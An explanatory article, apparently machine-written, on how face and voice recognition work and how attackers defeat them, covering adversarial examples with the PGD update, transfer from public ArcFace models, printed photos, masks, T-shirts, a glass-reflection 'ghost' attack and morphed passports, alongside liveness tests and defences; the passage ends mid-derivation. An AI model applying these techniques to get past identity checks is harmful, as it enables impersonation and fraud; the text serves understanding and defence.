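# Attacks on face recognition and on the authentication of images, video, audio and 3D capture, and the defences against them

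## How machines match faces and voices, and what an attacker can change

Face recognition automatically identifies people from pictures of their faces. Phones use it to unlock, border gates use it to compare travellers with their passport photos, and banks use it to check a new customer's selfie against the photo on an identity card. Speaker recognition identifies people from their voices. In both cases, software turns each sample into a list of numbers and measures how close two lists are.

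Separate tools are meant to determine whether a picture, video or sound recording is genuine. A bank that opens accounts online needs both kinds of tool, to check that the selfie matches the identity card and that a living customer was in front of the camera when it was taken. An impostor gets through if the software either mistakes a stranger's face for the customer's or mistakes a forged picture of the customer for a live one.

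### From a picture to a score

A face matcher begins with a detector, a program that finds the face in the frame and marks a few points on it, commonly the eyes, the tip of the nose and the corners of the mouth. The software then aligns the face by rotating, scaling and cropping the picture so that those points land in standard positions, in a square often only 112 pixels on a side. *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks* (Kilany and Mahfouz, 2025) reports that better alignment raised the accuracy of FaceNet, Google's face matcher, from 98.87% to 99.63% on a standard test, removing two thirds of its errors.

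A neural network next converts the square into a list of numbers, often 512, called an embedding or template, which represents the face from then on. Little of the original image data remains by this point. Da Hora (2026), who argues for abolishing the technology in *Frankenstein in the Pipeline*, traces the reduction from about 2 million pixel values in a surveillance scene to 12,544 pixels in the aligned crop, then 512 numbers, then a single score.

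The network learns to make pictures of one person point in roughly the same direction and pictures of different people point in different directions. None of the 512 numbers has a readable meaning on its own, such as "width of nose". A widely used training method is *ArcFace* (Deng, Guo and colleagues, 2018). During training, the network sorts millions of photographs by person, and each person has a reference direction in the 512-dimensional space. ArcFace adds a penalty of 0.5 radians, about 29 degrees, to the angle between a photograph and the direction of the person it shows, so the network must place one person's photographs much closer together than sorting alone would require. These angles fall from about 90 degrees at the start of training to about 30 at the end. Engineers then remove the sorting layer and keep the part that produces embeddings, which also works on people who were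 not in the training set.

To compare two embeddings a and b, the matcher computes their cosine similarity:

s(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The dot product a · b multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. Dividing by the lengths ‖a‖ and ‖b‖ makes the score depend only on the angle between a and b. A score of 1 means they point in the same direction, 0 means they are at right angles, and −1 means they point in opposite directions. *UFPR-PEs* (2026), a Brazilian face benchmark, uses the same method, including the 112-pixel crop and the 512 numbers.

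In the last step, the system declares a match if the similarity score is at or above a chosen threshold. The choice varies between systems. *City Sentinel* (2026), a surveillance system, declares a match above 0.35, while *Drishti AI-Event Guardian* (2026), which looks for missing people in crowds, requires 0.72. Both use ArcFace embeddings of 512 numbers. Scores from two differently trained networks aren't strictly comparable, but a pair of faces that scored 0.5 in both systems would be declared a match only by *City Sentinel*.

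Speaker verification works like face recognition, but with sound instead of images. At enrolment, the system computes an embedding from a recording of the user and stores it. To verify the user later, it computes an embedding from a new recording, compares it with the stored one and applies a threshold. *Scores Know Bobs Voice* (2026) describes this process formally. Voice embeddings tend to be shorter than face embeddings, and the network in *Beyond Short Segments* (2026) produces 192 numbers per voice. *ReDimNet2+* (2026) computes embeddings from four-second windows of speech and compares them by cosine similarity. It reports accuracy as an equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where wrong acceptances and wrong rejections are equally common. Very short recordings produce unreliable embeddings, according to the review *Spectrogram features for audio and speech analysis*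 (2026).

### How often strangers match

A matcher makes two kinds of error. The false match rate (FMR) is the share of comparisons between different people that it wrongly accepts, and the false non-match rate (FNMR) is the share of comparisons between two samples of the same person that it wrongly rejects. Raising the threshold lowers the FMR but raises the FNMR, so engineers usually choose an acceptable FMR and set the threshold to meet it. They score many pairs of different people and, for a target FMR of one in a million, set the threshold so that only the highest-scoring millionth of those pairs reach it.

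Good matchers can use strict settings and still reject few genuine pairs. The four commercial algorithms in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026) rejected at most 1% of genuine pairs at every setting from an FMR of 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million. The US standards agency NIST demands less in its *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), which require an FMR of 1 in 10,000 or better for every demographic group and recommend an FNMR below 5%.

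What such a rate means depends on how many comparisons take place. In verification, written 1:1, the user claims an identity and the system makes one comparison. In identification, written 1:N, the system searches a gallery of N enrolled people for whoever is in the picture. If each comparison with a stranger has the same independent chance of a false match, the chance of at least one in N comparisons is

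P = 1 − (1 − FMR)^N

and the same formula covers N different strangers who each try once to pass as the same user.

| FMR | 30 strangers try one account | One search of 10,000 people | One search of 10 million people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.3% | 63% | practically certain |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.003% | 1% | practically certain |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.00003% | 0.01% | 9.5% |

A setting that protects a phone well would therefore produce too many false matches in a search of a whole city. Dai, Taha and colleagues (2026), in *Contamination at the Operating Point*, note that large searches may need a false match rate (FMR) of 1 in 100 million or lower.

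Unlike attempts by thirty different strangers, thirty attempts by one stranger are not independent. The same face produces nearly the same embedding each time, so that person will mostly keep failing or keep succeeding. NIST limits repeated attempts anyway. After five failures in a row, or ten if the system also checks for a live person, each further try must wait at least 30 seconds. Biometric login shuts off after 50 failures, or 100 with the live-person check.

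Faces also form groups whose members resemble one another. In *Demographic Fairness in Face Identification*, Drozdowski, Rathgeb and Busch (2021) ran ArcFace on about 13,000 people. They found that false matches were almost four times as likely between two women as between two men, and about a tenth as likely between a woman and a man as within either sex. The risk of a false match in a search therefore depends on who else is in the gallery. They extended the formula for that risk to allow for this. The extended formula still overestimated the risk somewhat, but it closely predicted the gap between the sexes.

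Published accuracy figures at strict thresholds may be too favourable, because many benchmarks include people who were also in the network's training data. Training teaches the network to tell those people apart, so their highest scores against strangers are too low. This lowers the threshold, so more genuine pairs pass in the test than would in use. Dai and colleagues kept one model fixed and removed only the overlapping people from the test. The false non-match rate rose 3.6-fold at a false match rate of 1 in 10,000 and 13.9-fold at 1 in a million; removing the same number of people at random had no such effect. Anyone who copied a threshold from a test with this overlap would also let in more strangers than intended.

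Tests on new volunteers avoid that problem. In 2025 the US Department of Homeland Security ran the Remote Identity Validation Rally (RIVR), which included a track measuring how well commercial systems match a selfie to the photograph on a genuine state-issued identity card. The track tested 16 systems with 1,632 volunteers and three consumer phones (an iPhone 14, a Google Pixel 7 and a Samsung Galaxy S22), according to Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones*. To meet the department's goals, a system could accept at most 0.01% of impostors, reject at most 1% of genuine users, and fail to process at most 1% of selfies and 1% of cards. The minimum standard was looser, allowing 0.05% for impostors and 5% for each of the other three measures.

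Ten of the 16 systems met every minimum and five met every goal, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field*. Three systems rejected more than half of the genuine users. A researcher at the test site thought the cause might be configuration or trouble processing the images.

When the testers paired people of similar age, sex and race, the median system made false matches 11 times as often as with random pairs. *Shufti Recognised As A Top Performer in DHS RIVR 2025* (Fayyaz, 2026), a post by the vendor Shufti, gives the counts for one of the better systems, which made 146 false matches in about 7.9 million random pairs (1 in 54,000) and 50 in about 250,000 similar pairs (1 in 5,000). Only three of the 16 systems stayed under 0.01% for similar pairs. Paravision says in *Only Vendor to Meet All Goals, Including Resistance to Look-Alike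 Fraud* that its system was the only one of the three to meet all the other goals as well. A thief with several stolen cards can pick the one whose photo looks most like the thief, so the rate for similar pairs is a better guide to the risk than the rate for random pairs.

Even that thief presents only a real face. NIST's requirement refers to "zero-effort" impostors, people who simply present themselves. The guidelines state that the FMR does not account for active impersonation, which is one reason they allow face matching only together with a physical device the user holds, and don't allow voice comparison at all.

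### Judging whether a recording is real

Better matching does not protect against forgery. A deepfake is an image, video or voice recording that a neural network made or altered to show something that did not happen. A good deepfake of the right person should score high, because the matcher measures how closely the face or voice resembles that person's. Establishing whether a recording is real requires a different kind of evidence.

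A forgery detector looks for evidence in the recording itself. It is a network trained on real and fake examples to detect the traces that editing or generation leaves, and it estimates the probability that the recording is fake. A watermark is a signal that the maker of the content, or of the AI model that generated it, hides in the pixels or sound for a matching detector to read. With signed provenance, a camera or editing program attaches a record of where the file came from and how it changed. The record carries a cryptographic signature that becomes invalid if someone alters the file or the record.

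A detector can be used on any file, but its result may be wrong. Watermarks and signatures are more reliable, but only for files whose makers used them, and a file with neither may still be genuine.

### Where an attacker can act

An attacker usually wants either impersonation, which means being taken for a chosen person, or evasion, which means not being recognised or, for a forged recording, not being detected as a forgery. In *Attacks Against Face Recognition Systems*, Maple, Epiphaniou and Leyva (2023) selected 233 papers on these attacks and sorted the threats by whether they target the input, the stored templates, the model, the hardware, or the transmission and storage of data. They concluded that some of the most severe threats do not require great technical skill.

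In a presentation attack, the attacker presents a photograph, a screen, a mask or a loudspeaker to the sensor. A good print of the victim's photograph can be enough. The usual defence is liveness detection, which checks that a living person is in front of the sensor. The standard term is presentation attack detection, and testers score it by the share of attacks it accepts (APCER) and the share of genuine users it rejects (BPCER).

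In an injection attack, the attacker bypasses the camera and feeds forged video to the software as if it were live. A liveness check can't find a paper edge or screen glare, because nothing was held up to a lens. NIST recommends that whoever runs the check verify the sensor and the device behind it, for instance through signed statements from the hardware.

An attacker can also target the matcher. Someone with access to its training data can plant examples that teach it a wrong association, and someone who steals stored templates has a precise description of the face or voice to imitate. Even an attacker with no access can craft inputs that exploit how its network computes the match score.

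Every later comparison measures closeness to the reference stored at enrolment, so an attacker who enrols a reference that matches them under someone else's identity will pass later checks without faking anything. When people enrol from home, the reference is typically the photograph on an identity document. *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios* (2026) therefore describes three components in a remote check: document validation, face matching and presentation attack detection. Document validation appears to be the weakest. Only one of the seven document checkers in another track of the 2025 Remote Identity Validation Rally met the security target, according to Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective*.

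The last place is a published file, where there may be no sensor or account. Forgers release fake videos, rework them until they pass a detector, or try to strip watermarks. Ordinary people also alter their own photographs before posting them so that strangers' software can't recognise them.

### Adversarial examples

Several of these attacks use adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered on purpose, often invisibly, so that a neural network gives a wrong answer. If x is a picture that the model f classifies correctly as y, the attacker looks for a small change δ such that f(x + δ) is no longer y. Against a face matcher, the attacker tries to move the score to the wrong side of the threshold.

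An attacker can find δ with calculus. A network is a long chain of differentiable operations, so the procedure that trains it can also compute how a tiny change in each pixel would affect the output. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow et al., 2014) uses this calculation in a one-step attack, the fast gradient sign method, which moves every pixel value by the same small amount, up or down, depending on which direction increases the model's error. One of the networks tested misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

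The standard attack since then repeats that step and corrects course each time. It is called projected gradient descent, and Madry and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the benchmark for robustness. Its update is

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ)) )

Here xₜ is the picture after t steps, starting from the original or a point close to it. L is the quantity the attacker wants to increase. To impersonate someone it can be the cosine similarity between the picture's embedding and the victim's template; to evade recognition it can be minus the similarity to the attacker's own. The gradient ∇L(xₜ) has one entry per pixel value and gives the rate at which L rises when that value rises. The sign function keeps only the direction, +1 or −1, and α is the size of the step. Π, the projection, pulls any value that has strayed too far back to within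 a fixed distance ε of the original, and back into the range of valid colours. (The "descent" in the name is a leftover from training, where the goal is to lower L; here the attacker climbs.)

The limit ε applies to each pixel value separately, so changing unimportant pixels less does not allow larger changes to the important ones. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) explains that using only the sign of the gradient, and not its size, makes the largest change allowed under such a limit.

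A linear score makes it clear why changes too small to see can matter so much. An aligned face of 112 by 112 pixels in three colours has 37,632 input values. Suppose the score is a weighted sum of them,

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₃₇₆₃₂x₃₇₆₃₂

with weights that average 0.001 in absolute size and pixel values that run from 0 to 1. Let the attacker change every value by 2/255, two steps on the usual 255-step brightness scale, upwards where the weight is positive and downwards where it is negative. Every change now pushes the score the same way, and the total shift is

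(2/255) × 37,632 × 0.001 ≈ 0.3

That would raise the score for a pair of strangers from 0.1 to 0.4, past a threshold of 0.35. Random noise of the same strength would barely change the score, because its ups and downs mostly cancel. If all the weights have the size 0.001, the noise typically shifts the score by about 0.0015, some 190 times less. A matcher can therefore work with a grainy camera and still fail on an attacker's picture that looks cleaner.

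Goodfellow and colleagues argued that this accumulation is the actual cause of the vulnerability, because networks behave too linearly. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) computed how networks respond along the line from a normal picture to its adversarial version and found that the response bends more there than in random directions, the opposite of what the theory assumes. The arithmetic therefore explains how small changes accumulate but is a poor guide to the exact shift in a real matcher. The attacks still work because projected gradient descent recomputes the gradient at every step and can follow the bends.

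### What the attacker knows

The attacker needs the gradient to make the update, and needs the model to compute the gradient directly. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the model, including its weights. In a black-box attack, the attacker can at most send inputs and see outputs, which may be a similarity score or just a yes or no.

Keeping a matcher secret protects a company less than it seems to, because adversarial examples made on one model tend to mislead others, an effect called transfer. An attacker can run projected gradient descent on a matcher whose weights are public, such as a trained ArcFace model that is free to download, then submit the result to the secret matcher. Transfer is never certain, but networks that learned the same task from similar photographs often share weaknesses.

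The most direct defence is adversarial training, which means training a model on attacked inputs so that it learns to resist them. Madry and colleagues wrote it as a contest between two optimisations:

minimise over θ the average of [ the maximum over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

where θ stands for the network's weights, L is now the training error, and δ ranges over every change within the limit ε. The inner part is the attack and the outer part is ordinary training on whatever the attack produced. Each training step therefore has to run an attack first, which makes it slow. Kilany and Mahfouz add that such models remain vulnerable to kinds of attack that they did not train on.

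The same difficulty affects almost any defence. A filter that stops existing adversarial examples has been tested only against attackers who didn't know about it. An adaptive attacker knows the defence and designs the attack around it, for example by including the filter in the quantity L, so that each step of the climb takes both the filter and the matcher into account.

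## Photographs, screens and masks held up to the camera, from 2009

By 2008 Asus, Lenovo and Toshiba were selling laptops that logged their owners in by face. Nguyen Minh Duc of Bkis, a security centre in Vietnam, showed at the Black Hat DC security conference on 19 February 2009 that a picture of the owner could open them (Prince, 2009, *Black Hat Shines Light on Security Vulnerabilities for Lenovo, Apple and Others*). Bkis (2008) had published the finding in an advisory two months earlier, crediting Nguyen, Bui Quang Minh and two colleagues. They had used photos or videos of the users to log in to Windows Vista accounts, testing each maker's latest software at its highest security setting.

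Nguyen (2009), in *Your face is NOT your password*, rated the success rate of colour pictures on a straightforward try as high for Lenovo, medium for Asus and low for Toshiba. With brute force, trying many pictures in turn, it was high for all three. An attacker could take the pictures from a video call or a social network, or shoot them from a distance with a long lens. Nguyen saw no way to repair the flaw and advised the makers to remove the feature. MITRE's *CVE-2009-0655* (2009), the entry for the Lenovo software in a public catalogue of security flaws, describes the attack as presenting a "plain image" of the user.

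### Why a matcher accepts a picture

A face matcher is trained on flat photographs taken with many cameras in many kinds of light, and it learns to give all pictures of one person nearly the same embedding. To do this, it learns to ignore differences between those pictures, including paper grain and slight colour shifts. The embedding therefore contains little that would separate a face from a print of that face. A stricter match threshold doesn't help much, because a good print can score about as high as the person's real face.

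Better matchers may be easier to fool with prints and screens. *Detection of T-shirt Presentation Attacks in Face Recognition Systems* (Ibsen, Ide and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier experiments with these attacks and reports that most matchers accepted over 90% of them. One algorithm resisted better, but it also rejected many genuine users.

Google (2018) added a spoof acceptance rate to Android's tests because the false match rate leaves out deliberate impersonation. The new rate is the share of recordings or pictures of the enrolled user that unlock the phone.

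### Signs of life and how attackers imitate them

Liveness detection supplements face matching by looking for signs of a living face that a copy lacks. A passive check examines a photo or video already taken, and the user does nothing special. An active check changes something during the capture, for example by prompting the user to turn their head, and looks for the right response.

The oldest passive checks examine texture. Prints have ink dots and paper fibres where skin has pores. When a camera photographs a screen, the pixel grids of the two devices interfere and produce wavy bands called moiré. Early detectors measured such traces with hand-designed statistics such as the local binary pattern, which records which of each pixel's neighbours are brighter than it. Manasa, Patwardhan and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing Nylon Face Mask Attacks*, add glare, blur, colour distortion and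 sensor noise to these cues. All these cues weaken as printers and displays improve, and a blurred capture can hide them.

Some systems check for blinking, because a still photograph can't blink. An attacker can respond by cutting out the photograph's eyes and blinking through the holes, or by showing a video of the victim blinking. Android's *Measure biometric unlock security*, Google's instructions for phone makers, includes the cut-out photograph as a test for systems that look for blinks. Prompts for randomly chosen movements defeat a fixed recording, since the attacker can't know which movement comes next, but a person in a mask can follow them. The US testing laboratory iBeta has also had artists build props that mimic prompted movements, according to Biometric Update's *iBeta's biometric presentation attack detection testing levels up*.

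Coloured light can serve as a prompt that requires no action from the user. The phone's screen flashes a random series of colours, and the software checks that the face reflects each one at the right moment. A replayed video shows the lighting of the original recording, and the glow of its own display tends to obscure the reflection. Paper does reflect the colours, so the software must also check that the nose, cheeks and eye sockets reflect the light differently. A mask worn over a real face has that relief too, so it should be harder to detect. Strong daylight makes the reflected colours harder to measure, even on a real face.

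The last common cue is the pulse. Each heartbeat slightly changes the amount of blood in the skin, and remote photoplethysmography uses a camera to detect the resulting change in colour. A print has no pulse, and a mask hides the wearer's. However, the signal is very faint, and bare skin around a partial mask still shows a real pulse. A high-quality recording might also preserve some of the victim's pulse.

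Trained networks have largely replaced the hand-designed cues. Yu, Komulainen and colleagues (2021), in *Review of Face Presentation Attack Detection Competitions*, describe a 2019 contest on detecting printed photographs with the eyes, nose or mouth cut out, some held flat and some curved. None of the 13 finalists relied on hand-designed texture measures or blink detection. The winning network, which also used depth and near-infrared images, accepted only three attack images and rejected 27 genuine ones. But all the attacks in the contest were prints. Yu and colleagues report that networks trained on small collections had tended to learn the peculiarities of those collections, which may be missing from a new kind of attack.

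### Two error rates and one threshold

The international standard ISO/IEC 30107-3 defines the two error rates of a liveness check, whose full names are attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) and bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER). If the software gives every capture a suspicion score and rejects those that reach a threshold t, then

APCER(t) = attacks of one type scoring below t / all attacks of that type

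BPCER(t) = genuine captures scoring t or more / all genuine captures

Lowering the threshold t catches more attacks, which reduces the APCER, but it also turns away more genuine users, which raises the BPCER. Neither error rate is informative without the other, since a program that rejected everybody would have an APCER of zero. An operator chooses t according to which error does more harm. NIST suggests that an automated border gate, where attacks are rare and delays are disruptive, should limit the BPCER, while a bank should limit the APCER.

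When attacks are rare, a check with even a small BPCER can reject far more genuine users than attackers. Suppose 100 of 100,000 log-ins are attacks, and the check misses 3% of attacks (APCER) and rejects 5% of genuine log-ins (BPCER). It stops 97 attacks and rejects 4,995 genuine log-ins, about 50 for every attack stopped.

Testers calculate the APCER separately for each type of attack because software that stops every photograph but no masks would still have a good average score in a test made up mostly of photographs. A liveness test alone doesn't show that an impostor would get in, because the copy must also match the victim. Full-system tests therefore count only attacks that pass both the liveness check and the matcher.

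### What comparative tests found

NIST tested passive software in 2023. Ngan, Grother and Hom (2023), in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10*, ran 82 algorithms from 45 developers on about 20,000 stored attack samples and 21,000 genuine ones, nearly all of them still images. The nine types of attack included some meant only to hide the attacker's identity. NIST named just the types that several developers detected well, partly to discourage developers from tuning their software to particular attacks. For impersonation, the best results were these:

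| Attack | Lowest APCER at a BPCER of 1% | Lowest BPCER at an APCER of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible silicone mask | 0% | 0.03% |
| Photo or screen, edges visible | 0% | 0.01% |
| Photo or screen, edges out of view | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| Undisclosed type 7 | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| Undisclosed type 1 | 7% | 6.9% |
| Undisclosed type 4 | 13% | 20% |

Each figure comes from the algorithm that did best on that attack and measure. No single algorithm achieved every figure in the column, and most did far worse. When NIST zoomed in on the same 1,417 photograph attack images until the paper's edge and the attacker's hands were out of view, every algorithm made more errors. The algorithms had therefore been relying partly on signs of the paper to detect printed faces, and an attacker can hide those signs by holding the sheet closer to the camera. Averaging the scores of four good algorithms gave better results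 than the best single algorithm for every type of impersonation attack.

The test left out active checks and the special hardware that some phones have. It also used stored files, so nobody revised an attack after it was rejected.

The 2025 Remote Identity Validation Rally, whose matching track the previous section described, also had a liveness track, which tested six active and 12 passive systems. The Department of Homeland Security ran the rally with the Transportation Security Administration and NIST. The results came out in 2026, and Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reports that three of the six active systems and only one of the 12 passive systems met the minimum standard for APCER.

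The successful passive system, from Paravision, accepted 1.7% of attacks and rejected fewer than 0.5% of genuine users. Idemia Public Security's active system accepted 3.3% of attacks and rejected 4.8% of genuine users, and each check took 23 seconds on average. Identy.io's active system accepted no attacks but rejected 6% of genuine users, above the 5% limit reported in Biometric Update's *Aware reveals double results in RIVR's biometric PAD track*. A slightly more lenient threshold might have brought it under the limit but let some attacks through.

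These figures don't establish whether active checks are better than passive ones. *Identy.io achieves zero attack acceptance in DHS RIVR face liveness evaluation* (2026) explains that the passive systems judged samples the testers had already collected, while the active ones were tested on the whole capture process with real users. Genuine users could therefore fail an active check because the instructions confused them, as well as because the system misjudged them. Paravision adds that some active systems made more errors with older people.

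Results also vary greatly between tests. In the department's previous test of this kind, two passive systems accepted no attacks. Biometric Update's *ID R&D reveals top passive biometric PAD scores in DHS evaluation* identifies one of them as software from ID R&D, a company owned by Mitek. Their APCER of zero covers only the attacks used in that test.

### Why a photograph still unlocks most phones

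Seventeen years after the laptop demonstration, most phones tested by Which?, a British consumer organisation, had the same weakness. A printed photograph of the owner fooled 133 of the 208 phones it has tested since October 2022, or 64%. Speight's *Why using face unlock on a phone could be risking your data* reports failure rates of 53% in 2023, 72% in 2024 and 63% in 2025. Which? chose the models itself, so these figures don't measure the share of all phones in use that a photograph can fool. iPhones, Google's Pixel 8, 9 and 10 and Samsung's Galaxy S26 series passed, but Samsung's Galaxy S25 range failed.

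iPhones measure the depth of the face. The Pixels use an ordinary flat image, which means that good software can stop a printed photograph without a depth camera. Many makers of cheaper phones haven't matched that, and Android's rules don't oblige them to. The rules sort face and fingerprint unlocking into three classes:

| Android class | Spoof acceptance rate across all attack types | What it may unlock |
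|---|---|---|
| Class 3 | 0–7% | The phone, apps and their stored keys |
| Class 2 | 7–20% | The phone and apps, but not stored keys |
| Class 1 | 20–30% | The phone only |

All three classes have the same limit on the false acceptance rate for random strangers, 1 in 50,000, so a buyer comparing phones can't use that number to tell the classes apart.

A phone can therefore fail the Which? test and still comply with Android's rules. Class 1 allows up to 30% of simple attacks to succeed, and the phone demands a PIN or password after three failed tries. If the tries were independent, a thief with a photograph would have up to a 66% chance (1 − 0.7³) of getting in. But tries with the same photograph are not independent, so the attack may work every time on some owners' phones and never on others.

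In their replies to Which?, the makers relied on this distinction. Fairphone pointed out that its face unlock is Class 1 and that Android blocks it from financial apps. Honor called such systems a convenience. But a thief who gets past the lock screen can still read messages and use the owner's email to reset other passwords. Which? also counted 27 vulnerable Motorola and OnePlus models that, in its view, gave no adequate warning during set-up.

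A certificate for liveness software does not cover a phone's built-in face unlock, so a bank's app can run its own certified check on a phone that accepts photographs. ISO's summary of the standard (2023) limits it to methods of testing and reporting for attacks at the capture device. The standard sets no pass mark, and according to iBeta's *PAD Testing* (2022), no product may be called certified under it. The laboratory offers letters of conformance at levels that it defined itself.

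To pass iBeta's Level 1 test in 2022, a product had to stop all 900 attempts, which used six types of attack with at most $30 of materials for each type. Level 2 used five types at up to $300 each, including latex and resin masks, and allowed up to 1% of 750 attempts to succeed. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group for log-in standards, passed products at its higher level if they accepted no more than 7% of attacks.

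If iBeta split its 900 attempts evenly, each type of attack got 150. Zero successes in 150 independent attempts would still be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate of up to 2%. The limit on the share of genuine customers rejected (BPCER) can also be loose. Paravision's *Making Sense of DHS RIVR PAD in a World of iBeta* puts the usual limit at 15%, and many vendors don't publish the figure they achieved.

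The main gap is in the choice of attacks. According to Identy.io's announcement, iBeta's Levels 1 and 2 correspond to attack classes A and B in the 2025 rally, which also had a class C. iBeta has since added a Level 3, which uses custom-made, hyper-realistic masks and gives the tester more time to adapt.

### Masks, T-shirts and reflections

New kinds of copy keep appearing because a face can be shown on almost anything that can hold a picture. Manasa and colleagues ordered 28 nylon masks from a seller on Etsy, each with a person's photograph printed on the stretchy cloth. They used an iPhone 11 Pro to record people and mannequins wearing the masks on the face and on the back of the head. They then ran the resulting 51,218 attack images, along with 3,760 images of 100 real people, through five published detectors that had not been trained on such masks.

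For masks worn over the face, the equal error rate, at which APCER and BPCER are equal, ranged from about 2% for the best detector to 17% for the worst. The worst detector reached 28% when the mask was worn on the back of the head. Its results varied widely with the public datasets used to train it, so its weakness may lie as much in the training data as in its design. Manasa and colleagues didn't run a face matcher, so their experiment doesn't show whether one would match a nylon mask to its victim.

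Ibsen and colleagues had eight people wear 100 T-shirts printed with computer-generated faces, producing 1,608 attacks. An earlier study of the same shirts had found that two face matchers accepted the printed face about 99% of the time once the software had selected it. For the software to select the printed face, the wearer had to hide their own, because detection software found both faces when both were in view. When the wearer covered their face with their hands, the software found the real face in 8% of cases on average and the printed one in 99%.

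The best general-purpose liveness check in the earlier study had an equal error rate of 12.5% on the shirts. Such checks usually examine a tight crop around the face, which contains few signs that the face is printed on a shirt. Ibsen and colleagues' program uses the whole picture. It finds the person's outline and the lowest face in the frame, then measures how far the top of that face is below the top of the person. The distance is small for a real face and large for one printed on a shirt. This measurement separated the shirts from 152 genuine presentations without error.

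The method takes little computation and is easy to understand, but its designers built it for this one attack and chose the threshold that worked best on the test data. Someone who pulled the shirt up in front of their own face would put the picture where a head should be, so Ibsen and colleagues suggest also running a conventional liveness check.

A T-shirt or a mask replaces the attacker's face. In October 2026 Fitzsimmons and Czajka (2026), in *Ghost Attack*, described a way to lay another face over it. They adapted Pepper's ghost, a 19th-century stage illusion in which a sheet of glass reflects a hidden actor so that a transparent figure seems to stand on the stage. In the attack, a slanted pane stands between the camera and the attacker, and a tablet lying below it shows the victim's face. The camera receives a mixture of both:

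I_captured = (1 − R) · I_bonafide + R · I_ghost

I_bonafide is the light from the face behind the glass, I_ghost is the light from the tablet, and R is the share of light that the glass reflects. Fitzsimmons and Czajka estimated R at about 9% for ordinary glass at 45 degrees. Their formula gives 5% for a single surface, and a pane has two. If both faces are equally bright, the victim's face on the tablet contributes only 9% of the picture. At the strongest setting they tried, the tablet was ten times as bright as the face behind the glass, so the tablet contributes 10 × 0.09 = 0.90 and the face 1 × 0.91 = 0.91, which is close to an even blend.

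They recorded 100 face pairs at different strengths and tested five open-source matchers on 8,482 video frames. The figures below are the shares of frames that a matcher accepted as the person on the tablet, or as a third person who was not in the picture. FMR is the false match rate.

| Matcher | Person on the tablet, FMR 5% | Third person, FMR 5% | Person on the tablet, FMR 1% | Third person, FMR 1% |
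|---|---|---|---|---|
| MagFace | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0% | 0.04% |
| AdaFace | 8.4% | 0% | 5.5% | 0% |
| buffalo_l | 9.3% | 0% | 7.3% | 0% |
| VGG-Face | 6.1% | 20.4% | 2.8% | 0.4% |
| ArcFace | 6.7% | 25.3% | 0% | 13.5% |

ArcFace matched the largest share of single frames to someone else, 32.75% at the 5% setting, but most of those matches were to a third person rather than the intended victim, which would be of little use to a thief who wants one particular account. The figures for buffalo_l are more worrying, because all its false matches were to the intended victim, and in 27 of the 100 videos at least one frame succeeded. A system that keeps trying until some frame matches would have accepted those 27 videos. But both settings are very lenient. NIST's limit of 1 in 10,000 is a hundred times stricter than 1%, and the experiment didn't test a limit that strict.

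Fitzsimmons and Czajka also tested four detectors for morphs, which are pictures that blend two people's faces. At a 3% BPCER, the detectors missed between 16% and 61% of the ghost frames. Two of the four missed a higher percentage of a set of ordinary digital morphs than of the ghost frames.

The liveness results mostly measure how badly the three passive detectors handle screens. To make the experiment repeatable, Fitzsimmons and Czajka filmed "genuine" faces on a laptop screen instead of living people behind the glass. A face on a laptop screen is itself a textbook presentation attack, yet the detectors accepted 90% to 95% of these recaptures as live with the ghost switched off. With the ghost added at high attack strength, they accepted 80%, 88% and 96% of the frames, which was a lower rate for two of the detectors and about two percentage points higher for the third.

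Fitzsimmons and Czajka expect the same outcome with living people, because the matchers still recognised most of the recaptured faces. This evidence supports the matching results more than the liveness results. A living attacker behind the glass would blink, turn on request and have a pulse, so the attack could be stronger than the recaptures suggest. But they did not use a depth sensor, which might detect the glass or a difference in shape between the two faces.

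## Pictures that match more than one person, from 2014

Face morphing blends two faces in the photograph that a later check will use as its reference, whereas the ghost attack mixes them in front of the camera during the check. *The Magic Passport* (Ferrara, Franco and Maltoni, 2014) introduced the idea with a story about a wanted criminal who gets help from a friend with no criminal record. The friend applies for a passport with a picture that blends both their faces. The clerk sees a fair likeness of the applicant and issues the passport, and the criminal travels on it. The research group's *Face Morphing* page at the University of Bologna describes this work as the first demonstration that automatic matchers are very sensitive to such blends.

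An automated border gate compares a live picture of the traveller with the picture stored in the passport's chip. Two people can therefore share a passport if the stored picture is similar enough to both (Ferrara and Franco, 2022). Checks for forged documents and liveness checks don't detect this, because the passport is genuine and the traveller is a living person who holds nothing up to the camera.

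Smugglers have sold such passports. According to Biometric Update's *Bias and morphing remain challenges in face biometrics but measures are improving*, an official of Slovenia's interior ministry described cases that seem to have begun in 2020, when border officers caught several passengers from one flight. The passengers had already passed through automated gates when an alert Polish border guard noticed one of them. They wanted refugee status in Canada and had paid between 15,000 and 30,000 euros. Ngan and Grother (2025), in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) MORPH 4B*, NIST's guide for passport offices and border agencies, note that the known cases were found through traditional border and immigration work, and that the total number is hard to estimate without detection software.

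### Why a blend matches both people

A basic morphing program marks corresponding points on two photographs, such as the corners of the eyes. It shifts both faces to the average of the two shapes and then averages the colours. Newer programs generate the blend with a neural network, and neither kind takes much skill to use.

The blend has some of each person's features, so its embedding tends to land between theirs. In the ideal case it lies exactly halfway. If a and b are the two people's embeddings, each scaled to length 1, the halfway embedding is m = (a + b) / ‖a + b‖, and its similarity to either person is

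s(m, a) = s(m, b) = √( (1 + s(a, b)) / 2 )

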